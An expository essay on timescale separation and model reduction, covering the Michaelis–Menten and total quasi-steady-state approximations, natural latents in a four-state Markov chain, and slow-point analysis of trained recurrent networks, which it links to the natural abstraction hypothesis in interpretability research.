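Setting dC/dt = 0 is an approximation. C does change, but only as fast as S does, which is why biochemists call the method the quasi-steady-state approximation. If dC/dt were exactly zero, C would be constant, yet the formula makes C depend on S, which keeps falling. *Dynamical aspects of the total QSSA in Enzyme Kinetics* (2017) criticises several biochemistry textbooks for treating dC/dt = 0 as a true equality.

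### Two assumptions behind one formula

Michaelis and Menten derived their formula differently. They assumed that binding and unbinding are so fast that they stay in balance, with k_f·E·S = k_r·C. The result has the same form, but K_d = k_r/k_f replaces K_M. According to Transtrum and Qiu, this assumption requires binding and unbinding to be much faster than the step that makes the product. They also recover both versions of the formula automatically by following a parameter manifold to its edge.

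Briggs and Haldane published the quasi-steady-state version in 1925. They required only that the complex should form as fast as it disappears, whichever way it goes. The two constants differ by k_c/k_f:

K_M = K_d + k_c/k_f

If the complex nearly always falls apart before it makes product, k_c/k_f is small and the versions agree. Suppose instead that k_f = 100, k_r = 10 and k_c = 10, in arbitrary units. A complex is then as likely to make product as to fall apart, so K_M is 0.2, twice the K_d of 0.1. At a substrate concentration of 0.2, the reaction runs at 67% of its maximum rate in the equilibrium version and 50% in the quasi-steady-state version.

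### The slow manifold

The state of the reaction can be plotted as a point on a graph with S on the horizontal axis and C on the vertical axis. The point starts at the bottom right, with plenty of substrate and no complex. It quickly rises almost vertically to the curve C = E₀·S/(K_M + S), then moves slowly left, just above the curve, until the substrate is gone. This slow path is the slow manifold, and the law uses the curve to approximate it.

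Once the system is on the slow manifold, it has forgotten where it started. Holiday, Kooshkbaghi and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold learning for parameter reduction*, show this with two made-up equations:

dx/dt = 2 − x − y

ε·dy/dt = x − y

Here ε sets how fast y moves. In each run, x started at −1, y started at one of many different values, and the system was observed at three later times. With ε = 0.01, the starting value of y made practically no difference to the observations. With ε = 0.3, it made a clear difference, so predicting the system would require tracking both variables.

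Two theorems justify this for equations in which a small number ε multiplies the rate of change of the fast variable, as it does here. By Tikhonov's theorem, setting ε to zero gives a good approximation to the slow behaviour when ε is small enough. Fenichel's theorem concerns the curve of resting points that the fast variable has when ε is zero. If the fast variable returns to this curve at a definite rate when disturbed, then for small ε a slow manifold exists close to the curve, and nearby paths converge on it exponentially fast.

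To use the theorems on the enzyme, a modeller has to find its ε. Eilertsen and Schnell (2019), in *The Quasi-Steady-State Approximations revisited*, do this by rescaling. Let s be the free substrate as a fraction of S₀, and c the complex as a fraction of the most it could reach. With the rate constants above and S₀ = 1, the equations become

ds/dT = −s + 0.83·s·c + 0.083·c

ε·dc/dT = s − 0.83·s·c − 0.17·c

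where T is time in units of 1/(k_f·E₀) and ε = E₀/(S₀ + K_M). The amount of enzyme now appears only in ε and in the unit of time.

Lee Segel derived this ratio in 1988 and analysed it further with Marshall Slemrod. He chose it because it is an upper limit on the fraction of substrate consumed before the law applies. The complex takes a time of about 1/(k_f·(S₀ + K_M)) to build up, and during that time substrate is consumed at a rate of at most k_f·E₀·S₀. Multiplying the time by the rate and dividing by S₀ gives E₀/(S₀ + K_M).

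### One reaction with two amounts of enzyme

The slow time, (S₀ + K_M)/V_max, is roughly how long the substrate lasts. The table compares a small amount of enzyme with a hundred times as much. Its last two rows give the time for half the substrate to become product, computed first from the two equations for S and C and then from the Michaelis–Menten law.

| | E₀ = 0.01 | E₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast time | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
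| Slow time | 12 | 0.12 |
| Fast time ÷ slow time | 0.0007 | 0.07 |
| E₀/(S₀ + K_M) | 0.0083 | 0.83 |
| Half-way time, full equations | 6.4 | 0.10 |
| Half-way time, Michaelis–Menten law | 6.4 | 0.064 |

The law is almost exact when there is little enzyme, but when there is as much enzyme as substrate, it predicts that the reaction will reach its halfway point more than a third too early.

In the second case, the fast process is still about fourteen times faster than the slow one, so a gap in speed is not enough for the law to hold. Eilertsen and Schnell make the same point in general terms, that separated timescales are necessary for the law but do not guarantee it. The law also assumes that free substrate barely changes while the complex builds up, and that assumption fails here. The law puts 0.83 of the substrate into the complex at the start while also treating all of it as free. In the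 full equations, the complex peaks at about 0.58, by which time free substrate has dropped to about 0.27.

### How small is small enough?

Tikhonov's theorem guarantees the law in the limit as the amount of enzyme goes to zero, but real experiments use a finite amount. *Rigorous estimates for the quasi-steady state approximation of the Michaelis-Menten reaction mechanism* (Eilertsen, Schnell and Walcher, 2023) compares four ratios that biochemists have used to decide whether E₀ is small enough. All four go to zero as enzyme is removed, but none of them alone gives the size of the error, so a ratio of 0.01 does not mean an error of 1%.

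A small Segel ratio doesn't guarantee that the law stays reliable throughout the reaction. In the failed case, raising S₀ to 100 while keeping E₀ = 1 lowers the ratio to about 0.01. The law then works well at first, while substrate far exceeds both the enzyme and K_M, but it becomes unreliable as the substrate runs out.

*Accuracy versus Predominance* (Srivastava, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses E₀/K_M, which does not depend on the starting substrate. It proves that, once the complex has peaked, the true rate of substrate loss is at most the law's rate and at least that rate divided by 1 + E₀/K_M. In the worked example with little enzyme, the law is therefore within about 5% of the true rate. With E₀ = 1, the bound allows the law's rate to be up to six times the true rate.

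Their main finding is that the Michaelis–Menten law can be accurate without being the best reduction available. They compare it with a reduction that starts from the equilibrium assumption and corrects for the substrate held in the complex. In two of their simulations E₀/K_M was below 0.06, so the usual condition held. The Michaelis–Menten law was closer to the full equations with k_c = 10, but the equilibrium-based equation was closer with k_c = 4. The Michaelis–Menten law is sure to be the best of the known reductions only if E₀ is small compared with k_c/k_f. This condition is stricter than the usual one because k_c/k_f is only one part of K_M. The worked example meets it, with E₀ at a tenth of k_c/k_f.

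### Where modellers misuse the law

These conditions are easy to meet in the reactions for which biochemists devised the law. Enzymes that process sugars and other small molecules are typically about a thousand times scarcer than their substrates (Kim and Tyson, 2020, *Misuse of the Michaelis–Menten rate law for protein interaction networks*). The same kind of formula suits many gene circuits, where hundreds or thousands of repressor molecules compete for one or two binding sites.

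In signalling networks, by contrast, enzymes act on other proteins that are often present in similar amounts, but modellers have used the law there anyway. Kim and Tyson show that this can produce behaviour that the full equations rule out.

In one example, an enzyme called a kinase tags a protein with a phosphate group, and another enzyme, a phosphatase, removes the tag. When both enzymes are scarce and bind tightly, the system acts as a switch, so a slight increase in kinase takes the protein from almost entirely untagged to almost entirely tagged. When there is as much phosphatase as protein, the full equations give a gradual response, but the Michaelis–Menten version still predicts the switch.

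The error grows when such a switch is part of a larger circuit. Kim and Tyson let the tagged protein increase production of its own kinase. At background production rates from 0.19 to 0.82, the Michaelis–Menten version had two stable states, so the cell could remember which one it was in. The full model had only one, so the memory was an artifact of the reduction.

Tyson's own early models of cell division, built with Béla Novák and others, used the law in this way. They predicted that cells would have two stable states at key transitions, and experiments confirmed it. Later work showed that some of those models cannot have two stable states once the full equations replace the law, so those models had given no good reason to believe the prediction.

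The Michaelis–Menten law can also remove behaviour that the full equations produce. In one model, a repressor protein shuts down its own production by binding to the protein that activates its gene. If the two are present in similar amounts and bind tightly, the full equations can produce steady oscillations, but the Michaelis–Menten version cannot oscillate at any parameter values. This omission is serious because the mammalian body clock works with similar amounts of activator and repressor.

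In *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) expanded the enzyme reactions in a growth-factor model into their full steps. They could choose rate constants that kept the law's error below 10% in every individual reaction, but they warn that a condition derived for one isolated reaction is generally not enough inside a network.

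### A better slow variable

The proposed remedy still assumes that the complex reaches a quasi-steady state, but it replaces free substrate, S, with the total of free and bound substrate, Ŝ = S + C, as the slow variable. When enzyme is plentiful, free substrate drops quickly because it binds to the enzyme. Binding does not change Ŝ, which falls only when product forms, so the complex has more time to settle before Ŝ changes much.

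Substituting S = Ŝ − C and setting dC/dt to zero now gives a quadratic equation, whose solution is

C = ½·[E₀ + Ŝ + K_M − √((E₀ + Ŝ + K_M)² − 4·E₀·Ŝ)]

with dP/dt = k_c·C as before. This is the total quasi-steady-state approximation. Its own small parameter, a ratio of fast to slow time, can never exceed k_c/(4·(k_r + k_c)), which is always below a quarter. For the worked example with E₀ = 1 it is about 0.07, and the new equation puts the half-way time at about 0.10, in agreement with the full equations.

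In Kim and Tyson's examples, the total version removes the false switch and the false memory and restores the missing oscillations. *Modeling Networks of Coupled Enzymatic Reactions Using the Total Quasi-Steady State Approximation* (Ciliberto, Capuani and Tyson, 2007) had already extended this version from single reactions to networks. Its formula is more complicated, but a computer handles it just as easily. This example is useful for the search for abstractions because the best slow variable was not in the original list, and the modeller had to create it by adding two of the listed variables together.

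The remedy also has limits. When only a few molecules are present, chance matters, so modellers usually simulate individual reactions occurring at random times. They often use the reduced formula directly in these simulations, a shortcut that *Effects of Model Reduction on Coherence and Information Transfer* (2025) calls heuristic because nobody has derived it from the gap in timescales.

Song, Lee and Kim (2025) found a case where the total quasi-steady-state approximation fails badly (*Validity of the total quasi-steady-state approximation in stochastic biochemical reaction networks*). They simulated ten copies of a gene and ten repressor molecules that bind to them tightly and much faster than the gene makes RNA. The reduced and full models agreed exactly without randomness, but once randomness was included, the reduced model made far too much RNA. For their constants, the formula gives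 an average of 0.31 free gene copies, whereas the correct average is about 0.09. The failure requires the combination of few molecules, tight binding and nearly equal numbers of the two binding partners. Work on the conditions for reducing random models continues, for example in *Timescale disparity and the reduction of the chemical master equation* (2026).

### Parameters that an experimenter can measure

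The reduced equation has two parameters, V_max and K_M. A biochemist can find both by keeping the enzyme scarce and measuring the initial reaction rate at increasing substrate concentrations. The rate levels off at V_max, and K_M is the substrate concentration that gives half that rate. In the worked example with E₀ = 0.01, V_max is 0.1 and K_M is 0.2. Doubling the enzyme doubles V_max but does not change K_M, so K_M describes the enzyme and carries over from one experiment to another.

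Eliminating the fast variable removes some detail. An enzyme with k_f = 200, k_r = 30 and k_c = 10 also has K_M = 0.2. Where the law holds, we cannot distinguish it from the enzyme in the example by measuring the slow phase, although its binding is twice as fast and its unbinding three times as fast. This makes almost no difference to predicting the product, but studying how the enzyme binds its substrate requires measuring the first moments of the reaction.

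Fitting a rate law to data from conditions where it doesn't hold can give the wrong parameter values. Kim and Tyson generated data from the full equations with plenty of enzyme, fitted the Michaelis–Menten law to them and got values of K_M far from the true one. Fitting the total version gave the right value. The same error may affect predictions of how fast the liver clears a drug. About 60,000 publications have used the Michaelis–Menten law to make them, although the liver enzymes that break down drugs can greatly outnumber the drug molecules.

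An experimenter can tell in advance when the approximation is likely to fail, because the small parameter depends on quantities that she can measure or control. If E₀/K_M is too large, she can use less enzyme. White and colleagues observe that many complex systems have no obvious small parameter, which makes it hard to know beforehand which details matter. Similarly, nobody has identified a fast variable in a trained neural network, or a ratio that could be used to predict when ignoring one will lead to errors. To use timescale separation there, a researcher must first find out whether the network has slow variables at all. These may be combinations of many units, as Ŝ is a combination of S and C.

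## A four-state chain: when a slow variable is a natural latent

Timescale separation gives a modeller a slow variable but doesn't guarantee that other observers would use the same one. Wentworth and Lorell argue that in systems that move randomly between states, the slow part of the state should be an approximate natural latent, a kind of variable they prove can be translated between observers. If they are right, searching a network for slow variables is also a way to search it for natural abstractions. We can check this connection with exact numbers in a system with only four states.

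### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose we divide what we can observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a gas or one system at two different times. A latent is an extra variable, Λ, that an observer puts into a model to explain the observations. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, learning X₁ does not improve predictions of X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

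The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable region gives the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one region doesn't help predict their motion in a distant one.

The two conditions are demanding only in combination, since each is trivial to meet alone. X₁ is a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ has nothing more to learn from it. A constant is redundant because anyone can state its value without observing anything.

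We can measure in bits how far a latent falls short of each condition. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λ.

### Why natural latents translate

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and R a redundant variable, so that R = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. Because Λ is a mediator, f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent given Λ. But they are equal, and a quantity can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it does not vary. So R has one possible value for each value of Λ.

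The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. With two observed parts, the uncertainty left in R given the mediator is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The majority result is nearly redundant because the batches almost always agree unless the coin is close to fair, and seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result.

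The theorem applies to translation between two observers, Alice and Bob, who agree on the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Alice knows nothing else about Bob's. She can be certain that her latent is a function of his if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. Conversely, Bob's mediator could be X₁ itself or X₂ itself. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

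If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so they contain the same information. Otherwise, Bob's may contain a lot of information that Alice's does not.

### Four states in two pairs

The example is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Its four states form two pairs, {a₁, a₂} and {b₁, b₂}. At each step, the chain stays in its current pair with probability 0.999 and moves to the other with probability 0.001. In both cases, it is equally likely to land on either state of the pair.

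| Present state | Next a₁ | Next a₂ | Next b₁ | Next b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ or a₂ | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| b₁ or b₂ | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |

This matrix has the eigenvalues 1, 0.998, 0 and 0. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to the long-run distribution, in which all four states are equally likely. The others give the fraction of a departure from that distribution that remains after each step. An imbalance between the pairs shrinks to 0.998 of its size at each step, so it lasts for about 1/(1 − 0.998) = 500 steps. An imbalance within a pair disappears after one step, so the slow variable is which pair the chain is in.

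Let X₁ be the initial state, with all four equally likely, and X₂ the state t steps later. Let Λ be the initial pair. Mediation holds exactly, because the initial state affects later ones only through its pair. The initial state also reveals the pair with certainty. The only error comes from trying to infer the initial pair from the later state. The probability that the chain is in the other pair after t steps is

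p = (1 − 0.998ᵗ)/2

and the remaining uncertainty about the initial pair is −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Steps | Chance of being in the other pair | Uncertainty about the initial pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.44 |
| 500 | 32% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 43% | 0.99 |

The pair is an excellent natural latent over one step and still a good one over ten. It fails over a thousand steps because the later state contains almost no information about the initial pair.

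Translation between latents also fails. Suppose Alice uses the initial pair as her latent and Bob uses the later pair, which also mediates exactly. If the two times are one step apart, Bob's latent determines Alice's to within 0.011 bits, but if they are a thousand steps apart, it leaves hers almost completely uncertain, even though Alice and Bob agree on every prediction.

The horizon can also be too short. Wentworth and Lorell require a stretch of time over which one part of the state almost certainly persists and the rest is thoroughly mixed. In this chain the mixing takes a single step. Suppose instead that the chain, while it stays in a pair, keeps its exact state with probability 0.95 at each step. Over one step, the initial and later states share 0.71 bits beyond what the pair explains, so the pair is a poor mediator. Over twenty steps this falls to 0.01 bits, while the uncertainty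 about the initial pair is 0.14 bits. A slow variable is a natural latent only over horizons that are long compared with the fast process and short compared with the slow one. The enzyme reaction has a similar range of horizons, which starts once the reaction reaches the slow manifold.

### The same chain with two states

The chance of leaving a pair is 0.001 from either of its states. We can therefore merge a₁ and a₂ into one state, A, and b₁ and b₂ into another, B. The resulting two-state chain switches with probability 0.001 and gives the exact probability of being in each pair at every future time. This merging is called lumping, and biochemists also apply it to rate equations.

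Lumping stays exact over any number of steps. After a thousand steps, the two-state chain still correctly gives a 43% chance that the pair has changed, even though the later state no longer reveals where the chain began. Lumping also doesn't need a slow variable. If the switching probability were 0.3, the chain would lump just as exactly, but a single step would leave 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the initial pair. Closure requires only that the current pair give the best possible prediction of future pairs, however uncertain that prediction is, whereas a natural latent across time has to be recoverable from later states.

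A chain is strongly lumpable under a grouping if the groups form a Markov chain with the same switching probabilities for every starting distribution, and weakly lumpable if they form a Markov chain for at least one. The four-state chain is strongly lumpable. It would be only weakly lumpable if a₁ and b₁ left their pair with probability 0.002 and a₂ and b₂ never left directly. If both states of each pair were equally likely at the start, they would remain so, and the pairs would still switch with probability 0.001. But a chain that started in a₂ could not switch on its first step.

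In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) extend this idea to systems with longer memories. They put two histories of a system in the same causal state if both give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. In the original chain, histories that end in a₁ or a₂ give identical predictions, so that chain has two causal states, one for each pair, whereas the modified chain has four.

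They use causal states to define two kinds of closure for a summary:

- A summary is causally closed if its own history captures every distinction in the detailed history that affects its future. They prove that this is equivalent to the information-based closure that Rosas used for the gas in two chambers.
- A summary is computationally closed if its causal states are groups of the detailed system's causal states. For a summary of the present state, causal closure implies computational closure, but not the reverse.

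Their theorem shows that if the causal states are strongly lumpable under some grouping, the groups form a causally closed summary. Conversely, any causally closed summary of the present state corresponds to a strongly lumpable grouping of the causal states. Weak lumpability guarantees only computational closure. The results for strong lumpability apply to systems whose statistics do not change over time and whose causal states can all reach one another without being locked into a fixed cycle.

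The pairs in the modified chain have the weaker property, computational closure, but knowing whether the state is a₁ or a₂ still improves predictions of the next pair by about 0.001 bits. An observer might never notice this, but if an experimenter forced the chain into a₂, the two-state model would give the wrong probability at the next step. This matters for neural networks because researchers often test an explanation by changing activations, which can put the network in states it rarely or never reaches by itself.

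Closure does not pick out a single best summary either. Rosas and colleagues analyse a larger relative of the four-state chain, a random walk on a network whose nodes form tightly linked communities. Both the identity of the current community and its size are causally closed. With two communities of ten nodes and three of twenty, an observer could track which of the five the walker is in, or only whether it is in a small or a large one. Pure noise, such as a series of fair coin tosses, is also causally closed, since nothing in the detailed state helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues recognise such cases because they have only one causal state. The natural latent conditions exclude noise because a later coin toss contains no record of an earlier one.

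Researchers could use the theorem to search for closed summaries by running existing algorithms for finding lumpable groupings on the causal states. But Rosas and colleagues say that estimating those states from data is the main obstacle to applying the theory to large systems. They also point out that most groupings of a Markov chain are not lumpable.

### When there is no natural latent

An exact natural latent requires some function of X₁ to equal some function of X₂ with certainty. In the four-state chain, any state can follow any other, so only constant functions satisfy this. A constant does not mediate between X₁ and X₂, because X₁ helps predict X₂. The chain therefore has no exact natural latent over any horizon. If the switching probability were zero, the pair containing the current state would be an exact natural latent.

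At some horizons, even an approximate natural latent is missing. After a thousand steps, the initial and later states share only 0.013 bits, so a constant is a good approximate natural latent because there is almost nothing to explain. After a hundred steps, the pair leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty and a constant leaves 0.56 bits of shared information unexplained, so neither is close to natural. A researcher who studied the chain only at a hundred steps would have a perfectly closed two-state model but no assurance that another observer's latent would determine its variable.

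### Agents who almost agree

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, which two separately trained networks never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post by Wentworth and Lorell, shows that nearly identical predictions are not enough to guarantee translation.

Their example is a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out another million. Alice is almost sure the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is only about 50 bits, which is small for a system of this size. Yet the million-bit message is an almost perfect natural latent for Alice, and a constant is one for Bob.

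One could object that Alice and Bob don't nearly agree, since each is practically certain that the other is wrong. The post suggests that the divergence may be the wrong measure. But the divergence is closely related to the quantity that training a language model minimises, and 50 bits is not much by that standard. Two models whose predictions differ by 0.01 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) on average would be 50 bits apart after 5,000 tokens.

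In the post's partial repair, each agent builds a latent by redrawing every part of the system at random from its distribution given the other parts. The two latents still differ in content by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits, on average, on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. The post also proves a general bound for such latents, though it weakens as the number of variables grows. A follow-up, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, began with the question of what makes a marker's redness the same property as a car's. It shows that latents that stay natural when the proportions of a mixture change are also natural for each distribution in the mixture.

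### Objections to the wider programme

In 2023, the AI safety researchers Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined Wentworth's work on natural abstractions as a whole. They thought the subject was important but disputed how much he had established. Several of their objections apply directly to the chain.

The results concern information and ignore how a system represents it. Scrambling a message with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse preserves all its information but makes it useless to a reader. Wentworth agreed entirely with this point and said that representation had become his main topic. The later theorem does not resolve the problem. Suppose a network reads X₁, passes everything through one layer and predicts X₂ as well as anyone could from X₁. The activations in that layer must mediate between X₁ and X₂, so they determine any natural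 latent. But the network might represent the pair by whether two units agree, with neither unit revealing anything alone. A researcher could then know that the variable was present without knowing where to find it.

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains its information. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect that a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to represent the natural latent, though this is an intuition they have not proved.

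Another objection is that the answer depends on how we divide the world into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles that are always on the same side of a point. Each particle's position reveals the side, but this information is no longer redundant if we describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The four-state chain has the same problem. Let Y₁ be the initial state, and let Y₂ record whether the pair has changed and whether the later state is the first or second of its pair. Together, Y₁ and Y₂ contain the same information as the initial and later states. But they are independent, so the only natural latent is a constant, which carries no information about the pair.

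Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred division, because things interact with what is near them in space and time. This argument is convincing for the chain, where "now" and "later" are a more obvious division than Y₁ and Y₂. Jenner remained sceptical, since physicists regularly use centres of mass. The argument is even weaker inside a neural network, because layers and time steps offer natural divisions, but nothing comparable to distance determines how to divide the activations within one layer.

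The critics also objected that the theorems of the time described what survives at infinite distance, whereas useful abstractions apply over finite distances. A gear's rotation matters across a room but not in another galaxy. In the chain, no information about the initial state survives in the limit, and the pair is useful only because we stop well before then. Wentworth accepted this objection and later said that the finite case had proved harder than he expected. The 2025 theorems partly address the objection because they include explicit error bounds and apply to any two observed parts.

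He also withdrew a claim that the theory had all but proved that abstractions have few dimensions. Such a proof was unlikely because a natural latent can be as large as the thing it summarises, as Alice's million-bit message shows. Whether the useful ones are small is an empirical question, and the critics were troubled that the project had gone almost two years without major experiments. Wentworth mentioned some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and said that he ran experiments to guide his own thinking rather than to build a defensible case. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it gives other people little evidence for the hypothesis.

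### Convergence with errors

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, a more recent paper, gives a more encouraging answer about agents who almost agree, under different assumptions. It models an agent's picture of the world as a transducer, a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs probabilistically. Two transducers are equivalent from the outside if they give the same output probabilities after every sequence of actions. The paper examines whether transducers that behave almost identically must also be similar inside.

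The paper uses a generalised form of lumping to compare the transducers' internal structure. An exact homomorphism maps the states of one transducer onto those of another and preserves the probabilities of each step. Merging a₁ with a₂ and b₁ with b₂ does the same for the chain. An approximate homomorphism allows a small error in those probabilities.

Even some simple behaviours can be implemented by unrestricted transducers that have no approximate homomorphism between them. There is a positive result for linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose steps are linear operations on them. If a linear transducer with finitely many dimensions can produce a behaviour, then every smallest linear transducer whose behaviour is close enough to it maps approximately onto the smallest one that produces it exactly. The error grows in proportion to the difference in behaviour. The constant of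 proportionality depends on the behaviour, so "close enough" may mean very close. A similar result holds, under an extra condition, for predictive transducers, in which the present state, action and output determine the next state. The states of the smallest predictive transducer are the causal states of Rosas and colleagues.

These theorems apply to a neural network only if it contains such a machine in close to its smallest form. Experiments have found structure resembling predictive states in the activations of trained networks. The paper suggests that linear transducers may suit networks better, because activations are already vectors, but it states that no experiment is known to have found a linear transducer in a network.

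## Recurrent networks: finding slow variables in trained systems

Recurrent networks resemble the enzyme reaction more closely than other neural networks do, because they use the same weights at every step. At each step, the network combines its state (the list of its current activations) with the next input to produce a new state. Researchers don't know in advance which combinations of units change slowly, so they have to search for them.

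### Where the network barely moves

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a method that later studies built on:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Starting from many of these states, adjust the state, leaving the weights alone, to minimise q = ½|F(x)|², where F(x) is the rate at which state x changes. A state with q = 0 is a fixed point, where the network stays put. A state with a very small q is a slow point.
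3. At each such point, calculate how a small change in each unit affects the motion of every unit. These numbers form a matrix, the Jacobian, which approximates the network nearby by a linear system.
4. Find the matrix's eigenvalues. Each belongs to a mode, a pattern of activity that grows or fades independently of the others.

In a network that moves in separate steps, a mode with eigenvalue λ keeps a fraction λ of its size at each step. After t steps, λᵗ of it remains. Setting this equal to e^(−t/τ) gives the mode's time constant:

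τ = −1/ln|λ|

An eigenvalue of 0.995 gives a time constant of about 200 steps, and 0.5 gives about 1.4. Sussillo and Barak's networks ran in continuous time, where a slow mode has an eigenvalue near 0 instead of 1.

One of their networks had 100 units and received pulses of varying size at random times. After each pulse, it had to output the average of the last two, so it needed to remember two numbers. The search found a two-dimensional surface of slow points. At each point, two modes hardly changed and the other 98 faded fast. Only two of the points were true fixed points. Elsewhere on the surface the state drifted, but too slowly to matter much during a trial of about 30 seconds. This surface is a slow manifold like the enzyme's, although no one designed it.

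Sussillo and Barak also tried replacing the network with the linear system at the nearest slow point. For pulses of up to roughly 1 in size, the typical error was about 0.08 in storing the newest pulse and about 0.27 in moving the previous one to its new place in memory. When they added random noise to the network's weights, the slow surface stayed in about the same position, though the memory drifted faster.

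### One number for a whole review

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to a more practical task. Their networks processed reviews of businesses or films one word at a time and classified them as favourable or unfavourable. The main example was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what enters and leaves its state.

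The activity of its individual units looked unintelligible. But after training, two or three combinations of units accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state, and the roughly 500 fixed points that the search found lay close to a single curve. This is a line attractor, a curve along which the state can rest at any point. A word like "delicious" pushes the state towards one end, "mediocre" towards the other, and neutral words barely move it. The state's position is in effect a running count of positive and negative words, and the network's answer depends on where it ends up.

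The slowest mode lasted about 1,000 words, the next two about 100, and the rest less. The average review had about 175 words. By the formula above, 84% of a word's effect on the slowest mode remains after that many words, compared with 17% of its effect on a mode that lasts 100. The slowest mode lasted only about ten times as long as the next two, whereas the timescales in the enzyme example with little enzyme differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

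The reduction is meaningful and very small, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the network. The linear approximation was off by about 10% over one step, and the errors built up over a whole review, so the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch did only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so linear systems can do the task.

A running count also leaves out word order. On the business reviews, a simple classifier that ignores order scored 93.4%, while the LSTM scored 95.0%. Phrases such as "not bad" may explain some of the difference. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined such effects in an artificial task where "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. Each effect relied on modes that faded quickly, alongside the slow one that kept the count.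 In the enzyme reaction, we can discard the fast process because it settles and then follows the slow one, but in a network processing text, every new word sets off the fast modes again, and they affect what the slow mode records.

According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into N categories typically keep their evidence on a simplex of N − 1 dimensions, which is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four.

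### What separately trained networks share

In a companion study, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks with different designs arrive at the same solution. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, size, penalty on large weights and random starting point.

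In one task, the network had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. A representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each possible memory, and unstable fixed points between them that directed the state from one memory to another. The team drew each network's fixed points as a graph, with arrows showing where the state goes when it leaves an unstable point. These graphs were much the same across architectures, but the geometry of the activity varied with architecture and was similar among networks that shared one. By one standard measure of geometry, a trained network could even be more similar to an untrained one than to a trained network with a different activation function.

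This supports limited convergence. The researchers discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points (under 10% of the total), which removed some of the disagreement they were measuring. The number of slow variables also varied by architecture. When adding up a noisy signal, the simplest architecture used one mode with an eigenvalue near 1, while the gated ones spread the sum over many modes.

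Later studies found more variation. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions, though these fell into a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures for one task. Researchers use the term "solution degeneracy" for networks that perform equally well but differ internally.

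In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks to find out what controls how much networks trained on the same task differ. They compared weights after matching up the units as well as possible. To compare dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicted its next state, then checked how closely one network's rule could be rotated onto another's. To compare behaviour, they tested the networks on trials or delays twice as long as in training and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

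| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features from the random ones it starts with. The result for larger networks holds when feature learning is kept constant. In ordinary training, widening a network can weaken feature learning and so make the dynamics less alike.

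The results for harder tasks give some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, since these tasks pushed networks towards the same dynamics even as their weights moved apart. They also suggest looking for shared abstractions in how a network's state changes over time. The results for feature learning call for caution, because networks whose dynamics agreed on the training task behaved less alike outside it, which Huang and colleagues suspect is due to overfitting.

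### Tasks that do not need a slow variable

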